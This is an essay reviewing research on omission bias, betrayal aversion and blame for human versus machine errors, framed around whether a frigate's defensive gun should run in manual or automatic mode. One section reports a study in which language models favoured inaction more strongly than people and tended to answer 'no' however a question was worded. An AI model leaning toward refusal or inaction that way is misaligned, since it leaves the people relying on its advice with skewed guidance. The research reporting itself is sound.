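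Of 57 students, 37 rated John's silence as less immoral than either recommendation, and only one rated it worse. In a second story, a witness either lies to the police about a car accident or stays silent, and the police charge the wrong driver. For this story, 39 students thought the silence was less bad and none thought it was worse. Students who made a distinction rated the act an average of 27.6 points lower than the omission on a 100-point scale.

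The proportion of people who judge the action as worse depends heavily on the method. In a second experiment, John was about to recommend the dressing when his opponent ordered it, so he was clearly willing either to recommend it or to say nothing. Only 10 of the 33 students who thought John's intention was the same in both endings rated the recommendation as worse.

Of the 26 students who showed omission bias and gave clear answers about causes, 22 justified the distinction by saying that John's silence did less to cause the illness. Spranca and colleagues think that people discount one cause when another is more prominent, in this case the opponent's own order. An enemy who fires a missile is an extremely prominent cause, so if people reason the same way in war, a hesitant operator will seem to have contributed little to the deaths, even if a prompt shot would have prevented them.

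In another of their experiments, the decision-maker was a public health official, a physician or a patient. An infection had a 20 per cent chance of causing brain damage, and the treatment that prevented this had a 15 per cent chance of causing brain damage itself. A second version reversed the two risks. Participants rated each decision from −100 to 100. On average, they rated the official's choice of the lower risk 46 when it meant treating patients and 62 when it meant doing nothing. The gap between inaction and action was larger for the official than for a physician or a patient, but the differences between roles were small enough to be due to chance.

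People may dislike an action more without rejecting it. Participants rated the more harmful inaction above the less harmful treatment in only 19 of 144 comparisons. That preference requires a *k* above 20/15, or about 1.3. About half of Zikmund-Fisher's imaginary patients behaved as if their *k* were above 2. The experiments used different illnesses and questions, and their differing results suggest that people do not apply the same *k* to every decision.

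Judging a story doesn't affect participants' own money, so *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment* (Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues, 2021) used a game with real money, with 580 participants across its experiments. In one version, a player could press a red button to gain 40 units while a victim lost 120. Two other players could then use their own money to restore the victim's. If neither did, a bystander proposed fines for the player who had taken the money and the two who had not restored it, and the victim accepted or rejected the proposal.

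In another version, it took two players to cause the loss but only one to repair it, so punishing the single omission was the cheaper way to discourage harm. Participants still preferred to punish the acts, although they responded somewhat to the difference in cost. Many punished both, especially those who considered both punishments equally fair. In real settings, people who fail to act may therefore be held less accountable than people who act, without escaping accountability entirely.

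### The size of the effect

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 49 effects from 21 samples. It found an overall omission bias of *g* = 0.45, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77.

The statistic *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.45 means that the average person judging a harmful act is harsher than about 67 per cent of people judging the equivalent omission. If there were no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent. On this scale, the confidence interval runs from about 56 to 78 per cent, so the true effect could be slight or substantial.

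The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. If this holds in military settings, the members of an inquiry will be more prone to omission bias than the commander whose choice they review. Some tests suggested publication bias, where journals print positive results more readily than negative ones, but the effect remained after most of the corrections. The studies came from only 13 articles, too few to establish firmly what makes the effect larger or smaller.

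Nobody can convert *g* into *k*, because *g* measures how far apart two sets of ratings are, not how many more people would have to die by omission before the ratings became equal.

The results from the Spranca stories have replicated well. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the first experiment with 313 Americans recruited online. The original students read each story's endings side by side, but each new participant read only one. This is closer to an inquiry, which examines one disaster with no matching one for comparison. Compared with participants who read about an omission, those who read about an act rated the behaviour as more immoral, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations, and assigned more responsibility, by 0.40 to 0.53.

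They also thought the acts were more intentional. Part of the difference in blame may therefore reflect a belief that people who act want the harm more, which would be reasonable to consider in many real cases. That belief should matter less for the frigate, because the commander wants neither the sailors nor the helicopter crew to die. Both stories are about people who mean to do harm, so they are an imperfect guide to how people judge an officer trying to prevent it.

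### Do the vaccine answers show omission bias?

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, argued that the vaccination studies had not shown a general reluctance to vaccinate, or that such a reluctance would be a bias. They asked 103 undergraduates and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the vaccine and the disease were equally risky. Anyone with *k* above 1 should refuse, but a clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate.

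In further experiments, they found faults in the earlier measures that could make a majority seem to oppose vaccination when it did not. The main complaint, as Jamison and colleagues describe it, is that balancing one small probability against another requires a difficult calculation, and a simple choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating might reveal people's preferences better. Some people may also refuse any trade-off because of fixed beliefs about life and death. A parent who answers "zero" might be expressing such a belief, or distrust of vaccines, rather than a general preference for inaction.

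Connolly and Reb thought that expected regret explained the choices better than omission bias did. Participants tended to choose the option they expected to regret less. Those who expected to feel worse if the vaccine killed the child tended to refuse it, while those who expected to feel worse if the disease killed the child tended to vaccinate.

Baron and Ritov replied in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (2004), reporting new data that showed omission bias with methods they considered appropriate. They conceded that people differ widely and that some have the opposite tendency, an action bias, but argued that omission bias is still a concern even if only a substantial minority shows it. Much of the dispute is therefore about how common the bias is. For a fleet, the tendencies of the commander and a few senior reviewers matter more than whether 30 or 60 per cent of the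 public has the bias.

Their reply also changed the explanation. The new data suggested that the effect depends largely on whether someone causes harm directly or indirectly, and less on whether they act. An operator who fires and hits a helicopter kills its crew quite directly. A commander who ordered automatic mode weeks earlier has also acted, but the radar, the software and the helicopter's course all come between the order and the deaths. People may therefore judge the operator's shot more harshly than the commander's order, and omission bias would be a weaker reason against automating than it first seems.

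Evidence from real vaccinations gives Baron and Ritov some support. *Nudging Immunity* describes a study by DiBonaventura and Chapman in which adults who showed more omission bias in a hypothetical choice were less likely to take a free flu vaccine. Asch, Baron and colleagues surveyed parents for *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, and Baron and Ritov report that mothers who showed the bias were more resistant to the whooping cough vaccine. But these parents were not typical, because they subscribed to a magazine that had published articles for and against that vaccine. In each study, prior distrust of vaccines could have caused both the hypothetical answers and the real refusals.

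Connolly and Reb's objections do not explain away the results about salad dressing, false testimony and money. The evidence that people judge harmful acts more harshly is stronger than the evidence that they will accept more deaths to avoid acting. In a commander's choice, *k* measures the second tendency.

### When failing to act is worse

Most of the people in these stories had no special duty to prevent the harm, whereas the frigate's commander does. Haidt and Baron (1996), in *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, tested whether such duties matter in three experiments that varied whether the person who caused the harm was, for example, the victim's friend or a stranger, or a superior or an equal. Participants still judged acts to be worse than omissions, but the gap was smaller when the role carried more responsibility, and participants then seemed to look mainly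 at the outcome.

Haidt later summarised the finding more strongly on the web page *Moral Psychology*, writing that the difference "goes away" when a role requires someone to look out for the victim. It is safer to say that the difference shrinks. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018) complained that researchers had still not systematically tested how social roles affect moral judgments.

Even so, the finding fits the treatment of the *Stark*'s officers, who had an explicit responsibility to protect their ship. It does not imply that every commander will face more blame for missing a missile than for shooting down a helicopter. If the commander is responsible for both crews, the difference in blame should be smaller. If the aircraft is a foreign airliner, the commander's special duty may cover only the sailors, and reviewers could treat the missed missile as the worse failure.

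Expectations can have a similar effect without any formal duty. Norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986, holds that people react more strongly to a bad outcome when its cause was abnormal, because they can easily imagine the normal course of events. A driver who has an accident on an unfamiliar route seems to have more to regret than one who has it on the usual way home. Omission bias would then arise because doing nothing is usually normal. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay point out in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making* (2020) that past behaviour, the situation or social convention can make acting normal instead.

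Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007), in *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers*, analysed 286 penalty kicks. Given where the kicks went, goalkeepers would have done best to stay in the centre of the goal, but they nearly always dived to one side. The researchers attribute this to the norm of diving, which makes a goalkeeper feel worse about conceding a goal after standing still. The advantage of standing still might not last, because kickers would aim at the corners more often if goalkeepers stopped diving. But the case shows that experts with a lot at stake can prefer action when their profession expects it.

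The other example concerns earlier defeats. In *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002) described two coaches whose teams both lost on Sunday. One coach had brought in three new players and the other had changed nothing. Participants judged which coach would feel more regret.

| Result of the previous match | Chose the coach who changed the team | Chose the coach who changed nothing |
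|---|---|---|
| Won | 91% | 9% |
| Not mentioned | 78% | 22% |
| Lost | 31% | 69% |

Judgments of responsibility followed the same pattern as regret. When the earlier result was a loss, participants in one experiment rated the inactive coach 5.2 out of 7 for responsibility and the active coach 3.2. When it was a win, they rated the active coach 4.6 and the inactive coach 2.9.

An earlier loss had this effect only when it suggested that something needed to change. When an amateur team had lost to other amateurs, 38 of 50 participants expected the inactive coach to feel more regret. When it had lost to professionals, only 27 of 50 did, close to an even split.

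### What this means for the commander

Suppose a missile hit a frigate last month because its operator had too little time to approve a shot. If the commander of another frigate now leaves its gun in manual mode and it is hit for the same reason, reviewers will probably judge that omission severely. If another ship's automatic gun had instead shot down a helicopter last month, reviewers would expect the commander to keep the gun in manual mode. If the missile had got through because a power cable failed, the loss would be little evidence about which mode to choose.

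The gun's initial setting matters too, but its effect is hard to distinguish from a preference for inaction, because doing nothing usually keeps things as they are. In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron separated the two by describing situations that would change unless somebody intervened. People still preferred inaction. Baron and Ritov later found a separate preference for the status quo, which would give a ship's usual mode some advantage beyond the preference for inaction.

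Any of this can influence a decision even if the person deciding has no personal dislike of causing harm. In *The omission strategy*, DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban propose that people choose omissions partly because others condemn omissions less. By the same logic, a commander who expects reviewers to condemn inaction has a reason to act. A commander who personally weighs both kinds of harm equally could therefore show a high or a low *k*, depending on who will review the decision.

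None of these experiments provides a usable estimate of a real commander's *k*. Most of the participants were students or online volunteers, and the harms they judged included an upset stomach, a traffic fine and a lost football match. Military duty and recent attacks could easily outweigh a moderate general tendency to blame acts more than omissions, so the experiments do not support assuming by default that *k* is above 1 for an official whose job is to defend.

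### Advice from language models

Officials may also consult AI language models, which can have biases of their own. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of 285 Americans. In dilemmas that set a better overall outcome against a moral rule, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. The researchers traced the bias to fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general text predictor into a chatbot.

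Companies have since replaced the models in that study, and newer ones may behave differently. Most of the models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. A commander might therefore get a "no" from such a model both when asking whether to switch the gun to automatic and when asking whether to leave it in manual.

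## Is a death caused by one's own protection judged worse than one caused by an enemy?

The parents in the vaccine experiments may have been reluctant to act, or wary of a safeguard that could kill. In 2003, Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff removed the option of doing nothing so they could study how people respond to the safeguard itself. They described betrayal aversion, a special dislike of harm from something meant to protect, which is strong enough that people accept more total risk to avoid such harm.

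*The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants chose between two equally priced cars. One car's airbag left a 2 per cent risk of dying in a serious crash. The other's left a 1 per cent risk, plus a 0.01 per cent risk that the airbag would deploy with enough force to kill a driver who would otherwise have survived. The second car nearly halved the total risk, yet over two-thirds of participants chose the first. Misunderstanding the numbers does not explain this, since people took the lower risk when the choice was simply between 2 per cent and 1.01 per cent, with no mention of deadly airbags.

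Koehler and Gershoff found similar reactions to vaccines and smoke alarms. The Skeptical OB's 2011 blog post *Vaccination and betrayal aversion* describes an alarm version with the same totals, in which the risk of dying by fire is 2 per cent in a flat with an older alarm and 1.01 per cent in one with a newer alarm.

In 10,000 serious crashes, the safer airbag would prevent 100 deaths and cause one. Anyone who rejects it therefore has a *k* above 100, compared with about 2 for the reluctant parents in the vaccine experiments. A fleet commander with *k* = 100 would hardly ever automate. To save three sailors, this commander would accept automatic mode only if it raised the chance of shooting down the ten-person helicopter by less than 0.3 percentage points. The gun in the earlier example raises it by 10 percentage points.

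The participants saw only one pair of numbers, so the figure of 100 does not establish a rate at which people trade deaths. Someone who refuses any chance of death by airbag would have given the same answer if the airbag saved a thousand drivers for each one it killed. A risk of 0.01 per cent is also hard to imagine, so people may have reacted to the mention of a deadly airbag and ignored how rarely it kills.

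The reaction also depends on who owes protection to whom. Koehler and Gershoff's participants considered treason a greater betrayal when a military officer committed it than when an orchestra conductor did. A commander's duty to protect may therefore make harm from the defence itself look worse. It may also make a failure to stop a missile look worse, as Haidt and Baron's work on social roles suggests.

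### When the aversion weakens

*Safety First* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2011) reported five further studies of the emotions behind these choices. More people chose the safer product when the betrayal was an omission instead of an action, when positive imagery was added, when the risks were shown visually, and when participants were deciding for somebody else. The remaining study linked the size of the effect to how intuitively a person tends to think.

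The result for omissions suggests that people will object less to a defence that fails to fire than to one that shoots down a friendly aircraft. The Patriot battery at Dhahran failed by not firing, so betrayal aversion should have been weaker there than after Patriots shot down two allied jets in 2003, even though more than nine times as many people died at Dhahran.

The result about deciding for others matters more for officials, whose job is to make such decisions. The fleet commander is ashore, not on the frigate or in the helicopter. If distance weakens the aversion, the commander's *k* will be closer to 1 than the *k* of the people at risk, and the commander may approve an automatic mode that they would refuse. Similarly, people who imagined being physicians chose the flu vaccine more often than people who imagined being patients. Those who judge the commander afterwards may be less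 detached, since a newspaper reader can easily picture a son or daughter in the helicopter.

Choosing cautiously for others doesn't always mean choosing the lower total risk. *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* (Stone, Choi and colleagues, 2013) tested the theory that people are more cautious when deciding for others than for themselves where society values caution, as it does with physical safety. For a car buyer, the cautious choice is the car in which fewer people die, but a commander could sincerely regard keeping a person in charge of the gun as the cautious choice, even if it means two more expected deaths.

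Unlike an airbag, the frigate's gun may kill people other than those it protects. The helicopter crew might still feel betrayed, because they rely on the fleet's defences and expect those defences to recognise them. Passengers on a foreign airliner never relied on the gun. If betrayal aversion depends on the victim's trust, it should be strongest when the gun hits its own ship and weakest when it hits the airliner. It would then do little to explain reactions to the *Vincennes*.

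### Can a machine betray?

Economists use the term betrayal aversion for people's greater reluctance to take a risk when another person, rather than chance, decides the outcome. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) had students play a game for real money in which a player could take 10 points for certain or leave the decision to a stranger. The stranger could give each of them 15 points, or take 22 and leave the player with 8. In another version, chance decided between the same two outcomes. Players stated the lowest probability of the good outcome at which they would take the gamble. Across 833 participants in six countries, players generally demanded better odds when a person would decide. The difference was statistically significant in four of the six countries.

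Researchers remove betrayal from these games by replacing the person with a machine. *Trust Games and Beyond*, a review, describes an experiment in which participants took the gamble 63 per cent of the time when a computer made the decision at random and 49 per cent of the time when a person made it. Men accounted for the difference, and the review also cites an experiment with a result in the opposite direction.

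People vary widely around these averages. Aimone and colleagues measured 56 students individually and found that 45 per cent demanded better odds when the outcome depended on a person than when it depended on chance, while 32 per cent did the reverse. The gap averaged 4 percentage points overall, but 24 points among those averse to betrayal.

Researchers disagree about what betrayal requires, and so about whether a machine can betray anyone. Aimone and colleagues set out one view, that a betrayer must intend to gain at the victim's expense. Under that definition, neither a faulty gun nor an operator who honestly mistakes a helicopter for a missile would be a betrayer. On the other view, betrayal does not require intent. Koehler and Gershoff reasoned that people trust an airbag even though it cannot promise anything, and that they can feel betrayed when it kills.

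The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the definitions, because people rely on an airbag for protection but not on a chance device in a game. In that respect, an automatic gun is much more like an airbag. The feeling may also be directed at the people behind the machine, such as its manufacturer or the navy that installed it, in which case what they knew would matter a great deal. Bohnet and colleagues note that Koehler and Gershoff's participants felt worse about deliberate betrayals than about accidental failures with the same consequences, and chose heavier punishments for them. A navy that had ignored warnings about its gun would presumably face more anger than one surprised by a new fault.

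### Harm that somebody intended

A death usually seems worse when an enemy causes it, because the enemy intends it. The person who launches a missile at the frigate means to kill the crew, whereas nobody means the frigate's gun to kill a helicopter's crew. Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske (2013) found in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* that people judge an intended harm to be larger than an identical unintended one. In one of their studies, described in Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, 80 participants read about a company head who made a bad investment either deliberately or by accident. Across the studies, the effect appeared in estimates of money as well as in general impressions, and paying people to be accurate did not remove it.

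This lowers *k*, while betrayal aversion raises it. Suppose a judge counts each self-inflicted death as *b* deaths because a protector caused it, and each enemy-inflicted death as *m* deaths because somebody intended it. If nothing else affects the judgment, *k* = *b*/*m*. With *b* = 3 and *m* = 1.5, *k* is 2. If both are 3, *k* is 1, so a judge can look even-handed while exaggerating both kinds of loss. A commander with no betrayal aversion and *m* = 2.5 has a *k* of 0.4, which is low enough that the commander would choose automatic mode even in the ceasefire example.

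There are reasons to doubt that *m* is large in war. People can disagree about how much damage a bad investment did, but if forty sailors die, the count is fixed and only the perceived badness of each death can grow. Li, Xiao and Sun (2025), in *Which Matters More*, found that intention predicted blame less strongly when the outcome was severe, though they did not study the perceived size of a harm. Some enemy attacks are also partly mistakes. The Iraqi pilot who hit the *Stark* meant to hit a ship but apparently not an American one, so people who believed this had less reason to magnify the loss.

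The effect can also extend to one's own side. Ames and Fiske concluded that a desire to blame somebody fully accounted for people's exaggeration of intended harms. Their later paper, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, used methods adapted from animal research to measure that desire directly. Families who believe that a captain fired recklessly also want someone to blame, so they may see the harm as larger even though the captain never intended it. Ames and Fiske had public spending in mind, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* quotes their suggestion that policymakers sometimes devote too much to intended harms such as terrorist attacks.

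### Deaths from friendly fire and from enemy fire

Military writers generally assume that people mind friendly fire more than enemy fire. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that "to some" such losses seem less acceptable as an inevitable part of war, and that soldiers expect the enemy to shoot at them but do not expect friends to. The Defense Science Board (1996), in a report on telling friend from foe, thought that people might consider these deaths "even less acceptable" than those from enemy action. Neither body measured the difference.

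The behaviour of armed forces provides indirect evidence. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US Marine Corps readily admitted that friendly fire had occurred but was reluctant to identify which marines had died that way. A spokesman doubted that separating these deaths from those caused by the enemy would benefit the public or the families. The Corps evidently expected people to see the two differently. Nine British soldiers also died in that war when American aircraft fired on their vehicles, and the Office of Technology Assessment records considerable political controversy in Britain. This case is harder to interpret because the pilots belonged to another country's forces, so the controversy may partly reflect anger at an ally.

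The reaction may come partly from how few people the enemy kills. Friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 American combat deaths in the Gulf War, or 24 per cent, when military writers had commonly quoted 2 per cent. That figure was probably far too low, since the available casualty records for earlier wars put friendly fire at 12 per cent or more. But the same 35 deaths would have been 2 per cent of 1,750 combat deaths. Gadsden and Outteridge (2006), of Britain's defence research laboratory, observed that deaths from friendly fire stand out more when the enemy kills fewer people.

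People who judge an automatic defence by the share of deaths it causes will think it is getting worse as it saves more lives. In the frigate example with a likely attack, the expected deaths in manual mode are 3.4 from the enemy and 0.2 from the ship's own gun. In automatic mode they are 0.4 and 1.2. Total expected deaths fall from 3.6 to 1.6, but the share caused by the gun rises from about 6 per cent to 75 per cent. The Defense Science Board added that the public becomes less tolerant when its own side is much stronger, and that modern surveillance makes it easier to find out who killed whom.

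Survey experiments on wartime deaths have mostly varied who dies. In *Civilian casualties and public support for military action*, Johns and Davies showed samples of Americans and Britons stories about Western military action, with added information about foreign civilian deaths. *Weighing Lives in War* reports that Americans were significantly more willing to accept the accidental deaths of foreign civilians than those of American civilians in a fictional operation in Afghanistan. These results bear on the *Vincennes*, but they don't show how people would judge a sailor's death from the ship's own gun compared with the same sailor's death from an enemy missile.

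No published experiment seems to hold the deaths equal and vary only whether enemy fire, friendly fire or a malfunction caused them. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Each participant would read one account of how ten sailors died aboard the same frigate, with the same crew and precautions.

| What kills the ten sailors | Did anyone intend it? | What the frigate's gun does |
|---|---|---|
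| A missile the enemy aims at the ship | Yes | Works, but cannot stop the missile |
| A missile the enemy launches by accident | No | Works, but cannot stop the missile |
| A missile the enemy aims at the ship | Yes | Malfunctions and does not fire |
| The ship's own gun | No | Malfunctions and fires into the deck |

Comparing reactions to the aimed missile and the accidental one, with the gun working in both cases, would show the effect of intent. Nobody intends either the accidental missile or the gun's burst into the deck, so any difference in reactions to those two would come from the source of the harm, and betrayal aversion predicts that people will judge the gun's burst to be worse. Comparing the gun that cannot stop an aimed missile with the gun that malfunctions and does not fire would show how much people resent a protector that merely fails.

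Ratings alone would not yield *k*, so participants would also have to choose between defences that save anywhere from one to several hundred sailors from the enemy for each sailor they kill. Their choices would show whether the airbag result reflects a very high ratio or a refusal to trade lives at any ratio. Half of the participants could answer as sailors and half as the commander ashore. If the gap in ratings were as large as the average omission bias (*g* = 0.45), a study with about 80 readers for each account would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

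## Are machine errors blamed more than human errors?

Suppose the frigate shoots down a friendly helicopter. Whether the gun was in manual or automatic mode, the ship acted and its own weapon killed the same ten people. Anyone who judges one case more harshly is probably responding to whether a sailor or a computer made the mistake. Experiments on this contrast have mostly used robots and self-driving cars, although several concern weapons. Their results look contradictory, partly because some researchers asked about blame for the machine, some about its operator, and others about the leaders or companies that deployed it.

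### Blame for a mistaken strike

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of the US public. They varied a weapon system's autonomy and asked how much people blamed a drone operator when a mistake killed civilians. The more autonomous the system was, the less people blamed the operator, probably because an operator who makes fewer of the decisions seems less responsible. People's trust in the system's reliability hardly changed, so they were probably not excusing the operator for having bad equipment.

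When people blame the operator less, they may blame the machine, the people who chose to use it, or no one. In James Igoe Walsh's 2015 survey experiment on autonomous weapons, respondents still held political and military leaders accountable, and they also held the weapons' designers and programmers responsible. Automatic mode might therefore protect the sailor at the frigate's console from blame without protecting the fleet commander who ordered it.

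Bertram Malle and colleagues studied how people blame the machine itself, using a dilemma about a drone strike. Firing a missile at a terrorist compound may kill a child, but calling off the strike may allow a terrorist attack. Some participants read that a human pilot made the choice, and others that an artificial agent did. Malle and Scheutz report in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives* (2021) that many people were willing to judge a machine's decision morally, and that they thought machines and humans should follow the same norms.

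People judged the pilot and the machine less alike once they knew what each had done. They blamed firing and holding back differently depending on which agent was responsible, apparently because they could imagine different excuses for each. A pilot belongs to a chain of command and can share responsibility for firing with the superior who approved it. People less readily excused a machine in this way.

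The dilemma independently varies two of the three contrasts inside *k*, whether a human or a machine decides and whether the decision is to fire or hold back. It can't isolate the effect of whose weapon kills, because firing endangers the child with one's own missile and holding back exposes other people to terrorists. The frigate's commander faces the same combination. If people judge machines differently for firing than for holding back, no single amount of extra blame for machine error will describe their judgments. They might blame a gun more than a sailor for firing wrongly, but no more than a sailor for failing to fire.

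### The same mistake by a person and by a machine

*Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found no general bias against machines when a machine and a person did the same wrong thing. Its three studies, with 628 participants, described a human and a machine acting independently in driving, medicine or military decision-making. In the first two, people blamed agents that broke a norm more than agents that respected it, and the difference was about the same for humans and machines. In the third, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whichever was the machine.

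By contrast, *Road rage against the machine* (2025) describes earlier experiments in the United States and China in which people blamed a driverless car more than a human driver for identical harm. It also reports the same result in a new crash scenario. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI has since replaced, showed the same bias, but the older GPT-3.5 did not.

One possible reason for the disagreement is how much the participants had to guess. Malle's theory of blame, which *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) applies to mock jurors, holds that blame for an unintended harm depends on whether someone had a duty to prevent it and was able to. Readers know who was at fault when a story makes clear who broke a norm, but if it says only that a car hit somebody, they may assume that a computer, which never gets tired or drunk, could have avoided the crash. An official inquiry usually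 establishes what went wrong, so its members should have to guess less than people reading newspapers in the first week.

The result also depends on whether the human and the machine both made errors. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* contrasts a study by Franklin and colleagues, who found more blame for automated drivers in every situation they tested, with one by Awad and colleagues, in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. If only one of the two made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both did, people blamed the machine less than they would have blamed a human in its place. Military failures often involve this combination of errors. In 2003, for example, the Patriot's computer misclassified the British Tornado and the crew trusted the computer.

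Robots can also attract less blame than humans in general. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants blamed a robot somewhat less than a person or a group of people in nearly every condition, although blame depended far more on what the agent knew about the risk than on what kind of agent it was. Oddly, participants tended to blame humans more when harm followed than when it didn't, but they blamed the robot less. Perhaps serious harm makes people look for someone who can be sorry or be punished, and a robot can do neither.

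Rael Dawtry and colleagues found that people blamed simple factory machines more when they were labelled "autonomous robots" than when they were labelled "machines", because the first label made them seem more capable of acting on their own. *Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths* (2024), a University of Essex summary of the research, suggests that robots will attract more blame as they become more sophisticated or simply look more sophisticated. The frigate's gun could be described either way, since the Pentagon's directive counts it as autonomous but many sailors see it as just a gun with a radar.

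### Operators, makers and leaders

Working with a machine can increase a person's share of the blame, although Zwald and colleagues' results might suggest that it always reduces the operator's share. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reported four studies with 1,801 participants in which a team of two made a morally serious mistake and it was unclear which member was responsible. Participants assigned more responsibility to a human whose partner was an AI system than to one whose partner was another human. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the human, although people usually go easier on themselves. The proposed explanation is that people see an AI system as constrained by its programming, which leaves the human as the only team member who could have chosen otherwise.

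These findings are compatible if blame depends on the operator's role. Zwald and colleagues varied how much the machine did, whereas the team studies varied who the human's partner was. In manual mode, the frigate's operator decides with a computer's advice, and people may blame that operator more than one who relied on a colleague's advice. In automatic mode, the operator only supervises and may receive less blame than either.

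Research on partly automated cars gives some support to this. These cars drive themselves while a person watches and can take control, much as a sailor supervises the gun. According to the Society for Risk Analysis's *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, people are more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the driver when one of these cars crashes. This doesn't fit well with Awad's result, in which people were lenient towards the machine when both it and the human had erred. A supervising sailor therefore could not safely predict whether a particular inquiry would put more blame on the sailor or the gun.

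For fully autonomous cars, blame moves further from the person in the vehicle. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles*, 396 participants divided blame among the user, the pedestrian, the vehicle, the manufacturer and the government. Users received little blame, while manufacturers and the government received a lot. The government's share was larger in severe crashes. If this carries over to a navy, where the state buys, regulates and uses the weapon, the worst false engagements would bring the most blame to senior officials.

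Officials may be blamed even for a shot they did not control. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable*, found that lack of control does not fully excuse the users of driverless cars, because people expect them to foresee what might happen. Similarly, a fleet commander ashore cannot stop the gun, but knows that helicopters cross the strait every day and that automatic mode puts them at risk.

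People can also excuse the humans by blaming the machine. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) measured blame separately for an AI system, its designer and its user. Participants who blamed the system without mentioning the people behind it judged those people less harshly. When participants in another experiment read about real AI failures that involved a moral violation, they judged the AI's conduct to be more wrong, but not that of the organisation, the programmers or the users. Harsh judgement of a machine is therefore weak evidence that people will judge its commander harshly. No one was disciplined over the Navy jet that Patriot missiles shot down in 2003, which is consistent with this, although the batteries' training and the confusing reports they received could explain it just as well.

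### Choosing a drone before anything goes wrong

People may hold a machine to a higher standard before it errs, even if they do not blame it more afterwards. One form of this is algorithm aversion, the tendency to choose a human over an algorithm that is at least as good. One cause of this aversion is seeing an algorithm make a mistake.

For *Algorithmic Aversion*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka presented 999 American adults with a choice between two drones in June 2022. In the scenario, a United Nations force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria learns of a suspected training camp in a village. Its commander can send a drone whose pilot chooses the target or one that uses a computer program to choose it, and either might mistake civilians for insurgents. The force attacks with its own weapon in both cases, so the choice isolates the contrast between human and machine.

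| What participants read about the risk to civilians | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| The same for both drones | about 13% |
| Somewhat lower for the autonomous drone | about 61% |
| Much lower for the autonomous drone | about 66% |

The researchers reported the 7 per cent figure, and the others are rough estimates based on their odds ratios. The last two figures are close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

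Much of the initial resistance probably came from beliefs about accuracy. A separate group of 300 Americans, who read the version without risk figures, put the chance of a wrong target at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. Someone with those beliefs should choose the pilot even if they mind machine errors no more than human ones. In the model's terms, these people had a high estimate of *S*, the self-inflicted deaths that automation would add, but not necessarily a high *k*.

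That explanation doesn't apply when the risks are equal, at least for participants who believed the figures, yet about 87 per cent still chose the pilot. So a preference for human control is common, but it may be weak, because even a slight preference is enough to break a tie. Most people switched to the autonomous drone when it would endanger even modestly fewer civilians, so they gave machine errors only a little extra weight. About a third kept the pilot even when the autonomous drone was much safer. They may give machine errors a very large weight, distrust the figures, or object to letting a program choose whom to kill, however accurate it is.

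Rosendorf and colleagues also told one group that officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians, but this made no significant difference. In another survey, 57 per cent of respondents thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but these respondents were no less likely than others to choose it. Worries about accuracy seem to influence the public's choice much more than worries about accountability do.

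Accuracy also matters to people outside the United States. In February 2026, Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* reported the results of a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks had similar effects in all four countries, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, describes a Japanese survey in which people did not significantly prefer remote-controlled weapons to fully autonomous ones. These surveys measured support for weapons, and people who support a weapon may still blame someone when it kills a civilian.

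### How safe must a self-driving car be?

Research on cars has measured how much safer people want the machine to be, which the weapons surveys have not. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 1,048 people in South Korea and China about a series of risks, such as one road death a year among every 10,000 people. Some participants judged whether each risk was acceptable from human-driven cars, and others judged the same risks from self-driving cars. The researchers then compared the risks that an equal share of each group would accept. For deaths, self-driving cars had to be about 5.5 times as safe in South Korea and 4.7 times in China, which the researchers summarised as four to five times. For crashes that damaged only property, the figure was 3.5 in both countries.

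The comparison between groups is more informative than the risks themselves, because people also want ordinary cars to be far safer than they are. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), who first reported the Chinese results on deaths in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, noted that half of the respondents hoped the risk from self-driving cars would be about a hundredth of the present risk or less. Similarly, half of the Chinese respondents would accept deaths from human-driven cars only at about one ninetieth of the actual rate, yet they continue to use the roads.

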